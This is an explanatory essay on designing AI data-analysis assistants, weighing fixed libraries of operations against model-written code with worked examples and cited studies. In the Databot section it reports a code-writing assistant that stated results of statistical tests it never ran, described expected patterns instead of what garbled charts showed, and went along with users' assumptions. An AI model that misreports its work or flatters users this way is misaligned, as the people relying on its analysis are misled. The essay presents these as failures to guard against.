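# Fixed Operations or Generated Code: How an AI Assistant Should Be Allowed to Analyse Data

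## From a question to a computed table: the two approaches

An AI data assistant answers users' questions, asked in ordinary language, about tables of data. For example, a sales manager can type "What is the average sale by region?" and get back a table without writing a formula or waiting for an analyst. The assistant combines a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with ordinary software that can access the data.

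Developers disagree about how much of the analysis to leave to the model. Some give it a fixed library, a closed set of named data steps called operations, such as `filter` and `group_by`. A programmer writes each operation beforehand and declares its inputs and outputs, and the software refuses anything outside the set. Other developers let the model write free-form code, a new program for every request, usually in Python, with no limit on which functions it calls.

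### Four steps from question to number

Every design has four steps between the question and the answer. First, the model interprets the question. The second step is the method choice, which means deciding which records, definitions and calculation to use. Software then computes the result, and the model reports it to the user.

Method choice is where a simple question turns out to have several answers. Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, imagine someone at a manufacturer asking how many approved temperature deviations occurred last week, and getting the answer 17. "Last week" could mean the calendar week or the past seven days. The count could run over deviation reports or over the separate observations attached to them. Two systems can both print 17 and have measured different things. (Bray and colleagues work at MasterControl, which sells quality-management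 software and has a commercial interest in the tightly controlled design they propose.)

In both approaches, software outside the model does the calculation. A fixed library relies on tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model sends a structured request naming an operation and its inputs, other software runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. With free-form code, as in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model writes Python and the service runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment). If the program fails, the model can rewrite it until it works.

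An assistant can also have the model read the whole table and state the answer, without using software to compute it. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) point out in *Metadata-Driven AI* that leading assistants can either read the table this way or write a program, and that the model chooses between the two by criteria the vendors do not document.

### Why the model should not do the arithmetic

In *Keeping LLMs in Their Lane*, Joe Cheng (2025), chief technology officer of Posit, which makes software for data scientists, demonstrated how a language model can miscount data. He generated an array, or list, of random numbers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how long it was. The model answered correctly for 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, but it answered 1,000 for 10,000 numbers and 100 for 103. Cheng admitted that the round lengths had made the model look better, since a round number is a natural guess.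 Python's built-in function `len` gets the length right every time.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some newer ones count short lists easily. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5 counted short sequences correctly 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 100% of the time with 9 billion. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older open models on lists of 3 to 15 common words, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. When a model's answer was wrong, the correct count could usually still be recovered from its internal activations, so the error seems to arise late in producing the answer. Step-by-step reasoning helps, but *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy still drops when the count is large and the text is long.

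Addition has a similar problem. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew, mostly because they misaligned the digits or carried wrongly. The carrying errors looked independent, so if each risky carry fails with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them is correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Sales figures are usually much shorter, but errors can also build up over a long column. A model that made independent errors on one addition in a thousand would total a column of a thousand amounts correctly only about 37% of the time.

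Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in the same test when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the output. So an assistant can misreport a correct result, whichever design produced it.

*TableRoute* (2026) found that when models read whole tables directly, their accuracy fell from 76.3% on short tables to 63.9% on long ones. The models tested were all old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5). The best current models may well do better, but there is little direct evidence about them. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests models as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on statistical questions, but it gives them a Python tool instead of the table. The reason given is that models alone are unreliable at looking up cells, but the studies supporting this date from 2024.

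Even if a model never miscounted, software would still be the better calculator. It is deterministic, meaning that the same input, software and settings give the same output every time. It also leaves a procedure that someone can check, which a number read off a page does not. And it gives the model less to read. Pawlak and colleagues describe a 1.2-megabyte table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds. To write a program, the model needed only a 4-kilobyte description of the table's columns.

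### Tables and the basic operations

A table holds one record per row and one kind of fact per column. Here are six orders from an invented shop:

| Order | Region | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | paid | 100 |
| 2 | North | paid | 300 |
| 3 | North | refunded | 500 |
| 4 | South | paid | 50 |
| 5 | South | paid | 150 |
| 6 | South | paid | (blank) |

Four operations cover a large part of everyday analysis. `filter` keeps the rows that meet a condition, so filtering for "paid" drops order 3. `group_by` puts rows that share a value together, here three orders under North and three under South. `aggregate` reduces each group to a single figure, such as a count, total or average.

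`join` combines two tables by matching a column they share. If a second table lists a manager for each region, joining it to the orders puts a manager's name beside every order. A join can also produce wrong totals without raising an error. If North has two managers, each northern order appears twice in the joined table, and North's paid sales add up to 800 instead of 400. The average stays at 200, so a user who looks only at averages would not notice the duplicates.

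### The six orders worked both ways

The question is the average sale by region. With a fixed library, the model might request these operations:

```
1. filter     column: status   equals: paid
2. group_by   column: region
3. aggregate  column: amount   function: mean   blanks: ignore
```

With free-form code, it might write this Python, which uses pandas, a widely used library for handling tables:

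```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
paid = orders[orders["status"] == "paid"]
result = paid.groupby("region")["amount"].mean()
```

Both give North 200 and South 100. The steps are the same, and a reader who understands the list can more or less follow the code. However, the list specifies how to treat the blank, while the Python doesn't, because pandas skips blanks by default when it computes an average. This is an advantage of this particular list, since a list would also leave the choice unstated if its library's `aggregate` had an unstated default.

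With either form, whether 200 and 100 are the right answers depends on what the shop means by a sale and on why order 6 has no amount.

| Refunded order | Blank amount | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Ignored | 200 | 100 |
| Included | Ignored | 300 | 100 |
| Excluded | Counted as zero | 200 | 66.67 |
| Included | Counted as zero | 300 | 66.67 |

Every row of this table comes from software that works correctly. The model gets North 300 if it leaves out the filter, and South 66.67 if it replaces the blank with zero, which is a common step in programs. In the bird-strike example of Pawlak and colleagues, the generated program treats empty entries in the total-cost column as zero. This is harmless because the question is about the sum for each species, and adding zero doesn't change a sum, but the same code would produce the South error in an average.

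### Lists of operations before AI

The idea of building an analysis from a few standard steps goes back to at least 1970, when the computer scientist Edgar Codd introduced relational algebra, a mathematical treatment of tables. Every operation in it takes tables as input and produces a table, so the result of one step can be used in the next. Filtering and joining come from relational algebra, but aggregation, such as counting and averaging, has to be added because, as Bray and colleagues note, the purely relational operations cannot produce a count as a new value. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, includes both the relational operations and aggregation.

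Later tools let users keep the sequence of steps. In Wrangler, an interactive program for cleaning data, the user selected some cells, the program suggested operations, and each one the user accepted was added to a script. In *Wrangler*, Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2011) argued that such work should produce "an editable and auditable description" of the changes as well as the cleaned table. Their example script turns a messy file of American crime figures into a usable table in nine short lines.

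OpenRefine, a free tool for the same kind of work, keeps a numbered history of changes from the moment a user creates a project. The user can step backwards and forwards through it, or export operations and apply them to another file. This history is an operation log, an ordered record of the operations and their arguments, but the export is incomplete. It cannot include edits to single cells. In *Towards More Transparent, Reproducible, and Reusable Data Cleaning with OpenRefine*, Li, Ludäscher and Zhang report a second gap. When the tool merges variant spellings in bulk, the export lists each old and new value but omits the matching method that paired them, so someone could repeat the change without learning why the tool made it.

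### Which operations exist, and who combines them

"Fixed operations" can mean that a developer limits which operations exist or, separately, who combines them into an analysis. A fixed library restricts only the operations, though people who ask for one because they want predictable answers often assume that it also fixes the method. A model given `filter`, `group_by` and `aggregate` can still leave out a filter that the question requires. Bray and colleagues make the general point that if a model may choose between two deterministic procedures that compute different things, their determinism does not guarantee that it will choose the same one next time.

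Separating the two restrictions gives four designs:

| Design | Which operations exist | Who combines them | What the model produces for the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programs approved in advance | Those inside the approved programs | People, beforehand | A request for "average paid sale" by region |
| Named operations called one at a time | A fixed library | The model | `filter`, then `group_by`, then `aggregate` |
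| Programs in a restricted language | Whatever the language can express | The model | One SQL query |
| Free-form code | Anything the programming language can do | The model | A Python program |

The system that Bray and colleagues propose belongs in the first row. The model turns the user's words into a request with an agreed meaning, and fixed rules match that request to a program that engineers and domain experts have already written and tested. The model neither chooses nor writes the program. If no rule covers the question, the system reports a gap. Their programs use a small set of operations, but the design would allow any function that people were willing to approve when reviewing the whole program.

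Calling named operations one at a time leaves the combination to the model, which can look at each result before it picks the next step. A restricted language also lets the model do the combining, but in one piece. For the six orders, the whole analysis fits into a single line of SQL:

```sql
SELECT region, AVG(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid' GROUP BY region
```

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a plain-language question into such a query. Posit's querychat, for example, gives the model a description of the columns but none of the data. Ordinary software runs the query, and the SQL stays on screen for the user to read. Some companies add a semantic layer, a maintained set of business definitions that software uses to build the query.

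Posit also makes Databot, an assistant that writes free-form code, so the company offers both approaches. A program can also move from one design to another. Pawlak and colleagues have the model write unrestricted code once. After the user has checked the program, the application stores it and runs it on next year's file without calling the model.

### What trust requires

Someone who receives the figure "North 200" usually cannot check it against reality. The statistician John Chambers concluded from this that whoever produces an analysis, and whoever supplies the software, must make the result trustworthy and, if possible, show that it is. He called this duty the Prime Directive. Cheng breaks it into correctness, a method others can inspect, and results others can reproduce. An assistant that acts on live data also needs to be safe.

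A number is correct here if it answers the question the user meant to ask, so both the choice of method and the arithmetic must be right. If the manager wants refunds left out, the total of 300 for North is wrong even if the software added it up correctly.

A method is inspectable if a reader can follow it from the original table to the result. Li and colleagues set the demanding standard that a sceptic should be able to explain which operations acted on which parts of the data, and in what order. For the six orders, that includes explaining what happened to the blank.

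Even if a stored program gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, asking the same question again may produce a different result, because the model has to interpret the question afresh. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. In experiments by Bray and colleagues, several model-written procedures came out the same on every run and were wrong every time.

Safety concerns what the assistant can do besides answering. A request for an average by region should not lead it to delete a file, change an order or send customer records to a stranger. The early version of Databot that Cheng demonstrated ran Python on the user's own machine with no sandbox. Cheng conceded that this broke good security practice, but also vowed never to explore data without the tool again.

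## The case for a fixed library of operations

The argument for a fixed library is strongest for factual questions that an organisation has already decided how to answer. If a manufacturer has agreed what counts as a deviation and how to count one, having a model devise a new method for each request adds nothing, and the new method may be wrong. Bray and colleagues build their case on this point, and also try to show mathematically that a short list of operations can answer far more questions than one might expect.

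### An answer is more than a number

A deviation is a recorded departure from procedure. The count of 17 was already ambiguous because "last week" could mean two things and the count could be of reports or observations. Bray and colleagues add two more ambiguities. "Temperature excursion" could be a category that staff pick from a controlled list, or it could cover any report whose free text describes something similar. The count could also include or exclude voided reports. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible measurements, and several of them could come to 17 by chance.

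They therefore define an answer as *R* = (*m*, *v*, *E*), where *m* is the meaning that the system accepted for the question, *v* is the value (a number or a table), and *E* is the evidence, the supporting records, each labelled with its role. A separate certificate lists the data snapshot and the versions of the rules, program and operations that produced the result.

Under this definition, a system that counts the wrong records has failed even if its answer, 17, is the correct total. This is strict, but it makes sense when somebody acts on the answer, because an inspector who has to look into 17 deviations needs to know which records they are.

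### Eight families of operations

The proposed library has eight families of operations. A programmer declares each operation's input and output types, its parameters, what happens on an error, and which records it passes on as evidence.

| Family | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | Which records qualify | Only approved deviations |
| SHAPE | Which columns to return, and values derived from them | A duration converted to hours |
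| RELATE | How to combine tables | Deviations linked to the equipment involved |
| AGGREGATE | What to calculate, and for which groups | Deviations per site |
| COMPARE | The baseline or denominator | One site's rate against the average for all sites |
| WINDOW | The period or ordered range | This week against last week |
| RANK | The sort order, and what to do about ties | The five sites with the most deviations |
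| SIMILAR | Which fixed rule decides that two items are alike | Free-text causes grouped by similarity |

RESTRICT does the work of `filter`, RELATE that of `join`, and AGGREGATE that of `group_by` and `aggregate` together. The approved program that counts the deviations has five steps:

```
1. RESTRICT   keep the approved deviations
2. WINDOW     keep the previous calendar week
3. RESTRICT   keep those that fit the definition of a temperature excursion
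4. AGGREGATE  count each deviation number once
5. SHAPE      return the count together with its records
```

Specific steps resolve most of the ambiguities. Step 1 can exclude voided reports if the company's definition of the approved population excludes them. Step 2 specifies the calendar week, and step 3 specifies one definition of an excursion. Step 4 counts distinct deviation numbers, so a deviation with three observations attached still counts once. Counting distinct orders would likewise have kept the duplicated northern orders from inflating a count of orders, though not a sum of their amounts. Step 5 keeps the records needed to check the other four steps.

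### How logic turns into operations

The expressiveness theorem connects three of the families, RESTRICT, SHAPE and RELATE, to first-order logic, which builds complicated conditions out of simple ones using "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for every". Bray and colleagues show how to turn any question that the logic can state about a finite database into a finite program, made from these families, that returns exactly the right rows whatever data the tables contain. They also prove the converse, that every program made from these families matches some formula in the logic. The result is close to one that Codd published in 1972 about his relational algebra.

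The proof translates the question piece by piece. Selection is another name for `filter`. Projection keeps some of the columns and drops any duplicate rows that result. Union merges two tables that have the same columns, and difference removes from one table every row that also appears in another. In the table below, *T*(A) means the rows for which A is true, *U* means all the candidate rows, and the minus sign means difference. The examples use the six shop orders.

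| In the question | Operation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple condition | Selection | Refunded orders | 3 |
| A or B | Union: *T*(A) ∪ *T*(B) | Refunded, or in the South | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Not A | Difference: *U* − *T*(A) | Not refunded | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| A and B | Two differences: *T*(A) − (*T*(A) − *T*(B)) | Paid, and in the North | 1, 2 |
| There exists | Projection | Regions with at least one refund | North |

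The "and" row looks roundabout. Orders 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are paid. Removing the northern ones leaves 4, 5 and 6, and removing those three from the paid orders leaves 1 and 2, the orders that are both paid and northern. In practice an engineer would filter twice, but the proof needs a rule that works for any two conditions, however complicated.

These pieces can be combined. If the manager asks which regions had no refunds, the program selects the refunded orders (order 3), projects them onto the region column (North), and subtracts the result from the list of all regions, which leaves South. "For every" needs no new operation, because "every order in the region is paid" means "no order in the region is unpaid". Because each piece of a question translates exactly, the whole question does too, however deeply its conditions are nested.

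The example also shows why a library needs some form of subtraction. With only selections, projections, unions and joins, adding a row to the data can never remove one from the answer. But if the South recorded its first refund, it would have to drop off the list of regions without refunds. Questions about absence are common in quality control, where a manager may want to know which sites reported no deviations.

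Subtraction in turn needs a declared list of candidates. If the shop opens a western region that has no orders yet, the West belongs in the answer, but a program that takes its regions from the orders table will miss it. The West also counts as a region where every order is paid, because it has no unpaid orders. This is logically correct but might surprise the manager.

### Why counting needs more, and what "complete" means

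Relational operations alone cannot produce a count. Selecting the paid orders gives a table of five rows, but not the number 5. A logical formula can state that there are at least two paid orders by requiring two different ones, and a longer formula can do the same for five, but each number needs its own formula. The library needs AGGREGATE to return a count however many rows there are.

A second theorem adds the remaining families. If the library correctly implements a declared set of calculations (groupings, time windows, comparisons, rankings, fixed similarity rules and so on), then a finite program exists for every analysis that chains them together without loops. Bray and colleagues call this completeness for a stated class of analyses. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because the library's contents largely determine the class. The theorem does not supply an operation for a statistical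 test if nobody has registered one.

So "complete" does not mean that the library can do everything Python can. The relational core cannot follow a chain of unknown length, for example to trace a contaminated batch through every later batch that used some of it. The theorem also shows only that a suitable program could exist, and the company still has to write, test and approve it. How many real questions the approved programs cover has to be measured.

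The proof does show, though, that a handful of operations can support far more than a handful of questions, because they can be combined.

### Replaying an analysis

The replay theorem concerns what happens when the same analysis runs twice. If the rules that choose the program and all the operations in it are deterministic, repeated successful runs return the same meaning, value and evidence, as long as nine things stay fixed:

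| Held fixed | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|
| The accepted request | The model reads "last week" as the past seven days |
| The data | Someone enters a late report |
| Permissions | A second user may see only one site's records |
| Definitions | The company widens its definition of an excursion |
| The policy, meaning the rules that match requests to programs | A new rule selects a different program |
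| The catalogue of programs | An engineer corrects a mistake |
| The code behind each operation | An update changes how averages treat blanks |
| Rules for arithmetic and ordering | The software adds the numbers in a different order and rounds differently |
| The output format | The report shows fewer decimal places |

The arithmetic rules address a problem that Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) ran into in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*. They built a fixed tool for analysing the light that semiconductor films emit and ran it four times on the same data. Two of the output files were identical byte for byte, but a third differed by one digit in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient because of how computers round decimal numbers.

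Similarity scores need more care, since a rounding error can change which records the analysis includes. Suppose a rule keeps every report that scores above 0.80, and the computed scores can be off by up to 0.01. A report with a true score of 0.805 might then be kept in one run and dropped in the next. Bray and colleagues show that the selection is stable if every true score differs from the threshold by more than the maximum error *η*. For a list of the top *k* items, the scores of item *k* and the next item must differ by more than 2*η*, because one could be too low by *η* while the other is too high by *η*.

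The more serious limit is that the guarantee of repeatable results applies only after the system has accepted an interpretation of the question. If the manager meant the past seven days and the model chose the calendar week, the program will return the same wrong answer every time. Rerunning it also won't fix errors caused by incomplete data or badly chosen rules. The answer includes the accepted interpretation, so a user who checks it can notice the misreading.

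### How much should the model decide?

People who want fixed operations disagree about what to leave to the model. Bray and colleagues leave it the least, only the interpretation of the question. The policy does the rest. It fills in values such as a site or a date in the approved program, and it can also return a request for clarification or a refusal.

*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes a similar system for scientific computing, which handles requests such as comparing patterns of mutation in European and African populations across five chromosomes. Normally, someone would have to find the right data files, decide how to divide the work on a computing cluster, and write the configuration. In this system, the model only extracts what the researcher wants. Deterministic software then builds the workflow, so the same extracted intent produces the same workflow.

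Adamidis and colleagues give the model a little more freedom. It chooses which tool to call and with which parameters, while each tool contains one researcher's exact procedure for one instrument. The software checks every call against a strict specification. A call to their microscope tool that uses the parameter name `magnification` instead of `mag_label` fails before anything runs. As at MasterControl, the same result is guaranteed only if the model supplies the same parameters. They also warn that a model will try to work around an error, and that in science the workaround may produce a plausible but wrong result. They therefore give the model written instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

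Other designs let the model combine the operations itself. *InData* (2025) proposes that a model should solve multi-step problems with vetted tools and never write code, mainly to protect sensitive data. The open models it tested were poor at combining the tools. Such designs let users ask questions that nobody anticipated, but they also let the model choose part of the method, a freedom that Bray and colleagues want to remove.

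The most permissive version came from Observable, a company that sells software for analysing and charting data. In July 2025 its founder, Mike Bostock, published design principles for the AI in its "canvases", where users arranged tables and charts on a large visual workspace. The AI was to prefer visual operations to "opaque" code, and to write code only when the built-in tools were not enough. It was to work step by step, with the same tools and view of the data as the user, and every action was to be easy to undo. Under these principles, the purpose of a fixed library is to make analysis readable.

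In Posit's *The code doesn't lie with Mike Bostock* (2026), an interview from June, Bostock said that Observable was returning to notebooks, which mix code with its results, after about a year of work on canvases. He said that every visual interface seemed to sacrifice expressiveness and that building them was very expensive. Even a superb charting tool, he added, would not help a user who first had to find the data or combine it with a public dataset.

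When Observable released its rewritten product later in 2026, it dropped the cells that let users build tables and charts without code. It called the cells extremely limited "dead ends" that few people used. Some users objected. One teacher had relied on them to make students less afraid of a blank page, and another user missed being able to judge the quality of a new file at a glance.

Observable's experience weakens the case for fixed operations, because the company had a strong incentive to make its own design work. But its customers explore data and draw unusual charts, and many can program, so the experience may not apply to a factory that counts deviations the same way every week.

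### Chain-of-Table and what followed

*Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early version of the design in which the model combines the operations. It gave the model five operations: add a column, select rows, select columns, group and count, and sort. The model chose each operation based on the question, the current table and the steps so far. A second request to the model supplied the arguments, and software applied the operation to produce a new table. This cycle repeated until the model decided to stop and read the answer off the last table. Chains were short, and about 90% of the WikiTQ benchmark questions that needed any operations took between two and four.

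These operations were less fixed than MasterControl's. The model selected rows by listing their numbers itself, and when it added a column it also wrote the values. It again had to read the final answer from the table. An example in Wang and colleagues' prompt shows how that last step can go wrong. The question is which country had the most cyclists in the top ten of a race. The grouped table shows three each for Italy and Spain, but the answer given is Italy. RANK is meant to prevent this by requiring a rule for ties.

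*Chain-of-Table* beat the alternatives of its day, but it was tested on PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, which are long obsolete. Later work went in two directions. *Replacing Multi-Step Assembly of Data Preparation Pipelines with One-Step LLM Pipeline Generation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the operations but stopped choosing them one step at a time. Its system, Operation-R1, trains a small model to write the whole list of operations at once. On WikiTQ it made 9,309 model calls, compared with 17,078 for Chain-of-Table. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering the questions, accuracy was 69.9% when the model read the original table, 72.1% with Chain-of-Table and 83.8% with Operation-R1.

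The same experiments show how much accuracy depends on which operations the library contains. Operation-R1 could group and count but had no operation for sums and averages, and it correctly answered only 44.9% of the numerical questions in a benchmark called TableBench. Adding an `aggregate` operation, with no further training, raised this to 62.0%. On the questions where the system used the new operation, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.9%. Without the operation, the system had still answered these questions, often wrongly, whereas MasterControl's design would report that an operation was missing.

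*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) instead has the model write a single Python function, with a comment such as FILTER or AGGREGATE introducing each main step. The reader still gets a list of named steps, but no fixed library limits what the code under each comment can do.

### Who writes the programs?

The obvious objection to MasterControl's design is that somebody has to write a program for each kind of question, then review it, test it and update it as the business changes. Bray and colleagues accept this. They reply that coverage then grows deliberately, in steps that people can see, and that a company should ask what fraction of its users' questions the approved programs answer and what it would cost to raise that fraction. They have no figures for either, and say that only a representative set of real questions could provide them. Their design won their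 440-run experiment outright, but the experiment used only questions that the design already supported.

Adamidis and colleagues report some figures from a platform that eleven researchers have used for about six months. To capture a procedure, they interview its owner in at most three half-hour sessions. Writing the first version of the tool then takes about an hour. Most of the effort comes afterwards, when the researcher runs the tool on real data and finds out what is wrong with it.

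For the semiconductor tool, seven of the researcher's thirty interview answers contradicted the first version. For example, the programmers had assumed the wrong mathematical shape for the peaks and set a stricter quality threshold than she applied by eye. She had refined these habits over four years of doctoral work and had never written them down. A model that wrote its own code would have lacked this information too, so some of this work is needed to get the method right under any design.

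The finished tool has 22 functions. It cut the time needed to analyse one set of measurements from about two weeks to minutes, and its main result differed from the researcher's own by no more than 0.02. A smaller tool for electron microscope images, with eight functions, took about a day from interview to working version. If someone repeats an analysis often, a fixed procedure built this quickly almost immediately saves more time than it took to build. But researchers using a laboratory instrument ask the same few questions repeatedly, unlike a sales department, and six months is too short to show how much work the tools take to maintain.

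Both groups also accept that some work does not suit a fixed library. Adamidis and colleagues expect little benefit when a researcher has not yet settled on a procedure, or when an approximate answer is good enough. Bray and colleagues would let a model plan its own analysis when the task is to find a method.

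## The case for letting the model write code

Finding a method is a large part of everyday analysis. A manager who opens an unfamiliar sales file may not know which columns matter, whether the amounts are reliable or what to ask first, and nobody can approve a program for a question that hasn't been asked yet. Supporters of free-form code would give the model a live session in Python or R (a language for statistics) and let it work out a method as it goes.

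### How a code-writing analyst works

The model works in a loop, much like the one that Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, describe for their data assistant:

1. **Inspect.** The model runs a few lines of code that print the column names and some sample rows.
2. **Write.** It writes a short program for the question.
3. **Run.** Software executes the program in a sandbox.
4. **Read.** The output or error message goes into the model's context, the text it can draw on for its next step.
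5. **Revise.** The model corrects the program and runs it again, or moves on.

Suppose order 2 in the shop's file reads "300 USD" instead of 300. pandas then treats the whole column as text, and computing the average fails with an error. The model reads the message, removes the letters and tries again, which gives an average of 200 for North, as before. But if the model instead uses a common shortcut that turns anything that isn't a number into a blank, the program runs, skips order 2 and gives North's average as 100. Error messages don't help the model catch code that runs but computes the wrong thing.

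Revision also needs a limit. In *A Design Space for Data Agents*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined the ten best entries to a data-analysis competition they had organised. Nine of the ten capped the number of corrective attempts. The runner-up allowed at most ten attempts at a task, or five if none had produced a valid answer, and aimed for four answers that agreed. But agreement can mislead, as it did when the winning system voted on which tables to use. In two tasks, a table used by the reference solution got no votes in five rounds.

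### The arguments for code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), made the general case early on. (They are not the team behind Chain-of-Table.) Many assistants at the time acted by writing one tool call after another, as plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In the paper's system, CodeAct, the model wrote Python instead.

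One argument for letting the model write code is that Python already has packages for a huge range of tasks, whereas somebody has to write each tool in a fixed set of tools. This matters because a few of analysts' requests, such as totals by region, come up every day, but a great many others come up only once.

For example, tracing a contaminated batch, which the basic relational operations can't do, takes only a few lines of Python. Each row of the table `uses` records that one batch (`output`) contains some of another (`input`):

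```python
affected = {"B17"}
new = affected
while new:
    new = set(uses.loc[uses["input"].isin(new), "output"]) - affected
    affected = affected | new
```

The program finds the batches made from B17, then the batches made from those, and stops when it finds no new ones. An assistant that called one `join` at a time would need at least one call per generation of batches, and the model would have to decide after each call whether to continue. A library could include a `trace` operation, but only if somebody had foreseen the need.

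Wang and colleagues also argued for CodeAct because it allows loops like this. One script can repeat a step for every input, choose between steps with an if-statement, and store results for later use. They tested 17 models, all now obsolete, on 82 tasks, most of which needed several tool calls. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text calls, and it took an average of 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text calls. On simpler tasks needing only one call, code did about as well as the other formats or somewhat better for most models, so much of the gain probably came from combining tools.

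Wang and colleagues also argued that models know Python well because their training data contains so much of it, while developers have to produce examples of any special format for tool calls. This argument is probably weaker now. Even in 2024, the commercial models handled JSON decently, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the companies behind them had trained them to do so.

Finally, a script is a record of what the assistant did. The 2024 survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* defines code as formal language that people can read and machines can run. A reader who knows Python can follow the batch-tracing program line by line, and anyone can run it again. But a script can leave an important choice to a default, as happened with the blank amount in order 6.

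### Keeping data out of the model's context

By November 2025, supporters of code were also arguing that it could cut costs. That month Anthropic published an engineering post about assistants that can call hundreds or thousands of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard it had launched a year earlier for connecting models to outside systems. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every extra token makes a request slower and more expensive. Direct tool calls use up tokens because the model usually reads the description of every tool before it starts, and every intermediate result passes through its context.

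In the post's example, a user asks the assistant to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce, a sales database. With direct calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again in the next call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes when copying so much text.

With code execution, the tools appear as files in a folder. The model looks through the folder, opens the two files it needs and writes a short script that passes the transcript from one system to the other. The transcript stays in the sandbox, and the model sees only what the script prints or returns. Similarly, a script can filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model five rows. The software can also replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them.

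The post's most striking figure is a drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%. Anthropic attributes this to loading only the tool descriptions the task needs, which doesn't strictly require code. The post suggests an alternative, a search tool that finds the relevant descriptions. A library with a few dozen operations would save much less this way. For data analysis, keeping large tables out of the context matters more, but a fixed library can do that too if each operation stores its result and returns only a name for it.

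Developers still decide which outside actions are possible in this design, provided the sandbox blocks other routes, because the script reaches Google Drive and Salesforce through listed tools that developers wrote. The model decides how to combine those actions and what to calculate in between. It can also save a function that works and reuse it later, so generated code can gradually grow into a library. Anthropic acknowledges that running generated code needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, and that direct tool calls avoid this overhead.

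### Databot, exciting and dangerous

Posit's Databot shows what free-form code can do in data exploration. It began in December 2024, when Joe Cheng gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet some simple instructions and full access to a live R or Python session. In Posit's June 2026 history of its data assistants, Cheng recalled that giving a model so much power had seemed "hopelessly reckless".

*Introducing Databot* (Altman, 2025) describes the released version, which wrote code, ran it, commented on the output, and then stopped to suggest three to five next steps. The user picked one or typed something else. Given a list of the Titanic's passengers, Databot suggested extracting the titles from their names and comparing survival by title, an operation that few people designing a fixed library would think to include. Users could also ask it to check the data for problems, and then to look harder. At the end,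 it could export the useful parts of a session as a report containing the code, which the user was supposed to review.

Cheng called Databot "the most exciting software I've worked on, and also the most dangerous". He and Altman explained the danger in *Databot is not a flotation device* (Cheng and Altman, 2025). Databot sometimes ran unsuitable statistical tests, or reported statistics from tests it had never run. When a chart came out garbled, it tended to describe an expected pattern instead of what the chart showed. It also tended to agree with the user's assumptions. Because it worked fast and wrote confidently, users could easily stop checking its work. Cheng and Altman compared it to swimming fins, which help a swimmer go faster but won't save someone who can't swim.

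Readers' preferences may add to the problem. On DSArena, a website where 779 users voted on pairs of anonymous analyses, Sun and colleagues found that users preferred longer reports with more figures more often than AI judges did. The judges put more emphasis on validation and consistent numbers.

By June 2026, Cheng thought the warning read "a bit alarmist". Models had improved, and millions of people had become used to AI tools that run code. Although Databot could already run any code, he now thought its main weakness was that it was too narrow. Users who found something interesting immediately wanted a data-cleaning script or an interactive app, and Databot was clumsy at making these. Posit replaced it with a general-purpose assistant, which Posit says became the default in its Positron programming environment with the July 2026 version.

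Altman and Couch (2026), in *2026-03-27 AI Newsletter*, say that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, confirmed Posit's belief that trustworthy data assistants were within reach. Posit sells a subscription to its assistant, so it has an interest in saying so, but it also publishes tests on which models do badly. In one of them, bluffbench, a model plots data that contradicts its expectations and describes the result. The hardest version uses a well-known dataset that has been secretly altered. Posit reported that the best score on this version rose from 12% for a model released in September 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026.

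A harder successor followed in July, with realistic flaws hidden in the data. For example, cholesterol values from one study site all lie on a straight line because somebody filled them in with estimates. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 16%, according to Posit. Models usually report more obvious flaws instead of these subtle ones. Posit has its assistant run only a few pieces of code at a time during exploration so that the user can keep up.

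### Hiding patterns in tables

*SleuthBench*, from September 2026, tests more directly whether freely written code is enough to find patterns in data. Such tests are difficult because nobody knows every pattern in a real table, and models may have memorised famous ones. The benchmark therefore takes six public tables, cut to 1,000 rows each, and plants patterns in copies. One edit makes the outcome peak at a middle value of some column and fall on both sides. A separate program checks that the planted pattern is detectable and that no rival pattern makes the answer ambiguous.

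Six models each answered 140 questions with a Python session as their only tool. Seventy-six questions were about faults in the data, such as which category label really means "unknown", and 64 were about effects, meaning how the columns influence an outcome. In a second round, the models could also consult statistics that a fixed procedure had computed beforehand, including fitted curves showing how single columns and pairs of columns relate to the outcome.

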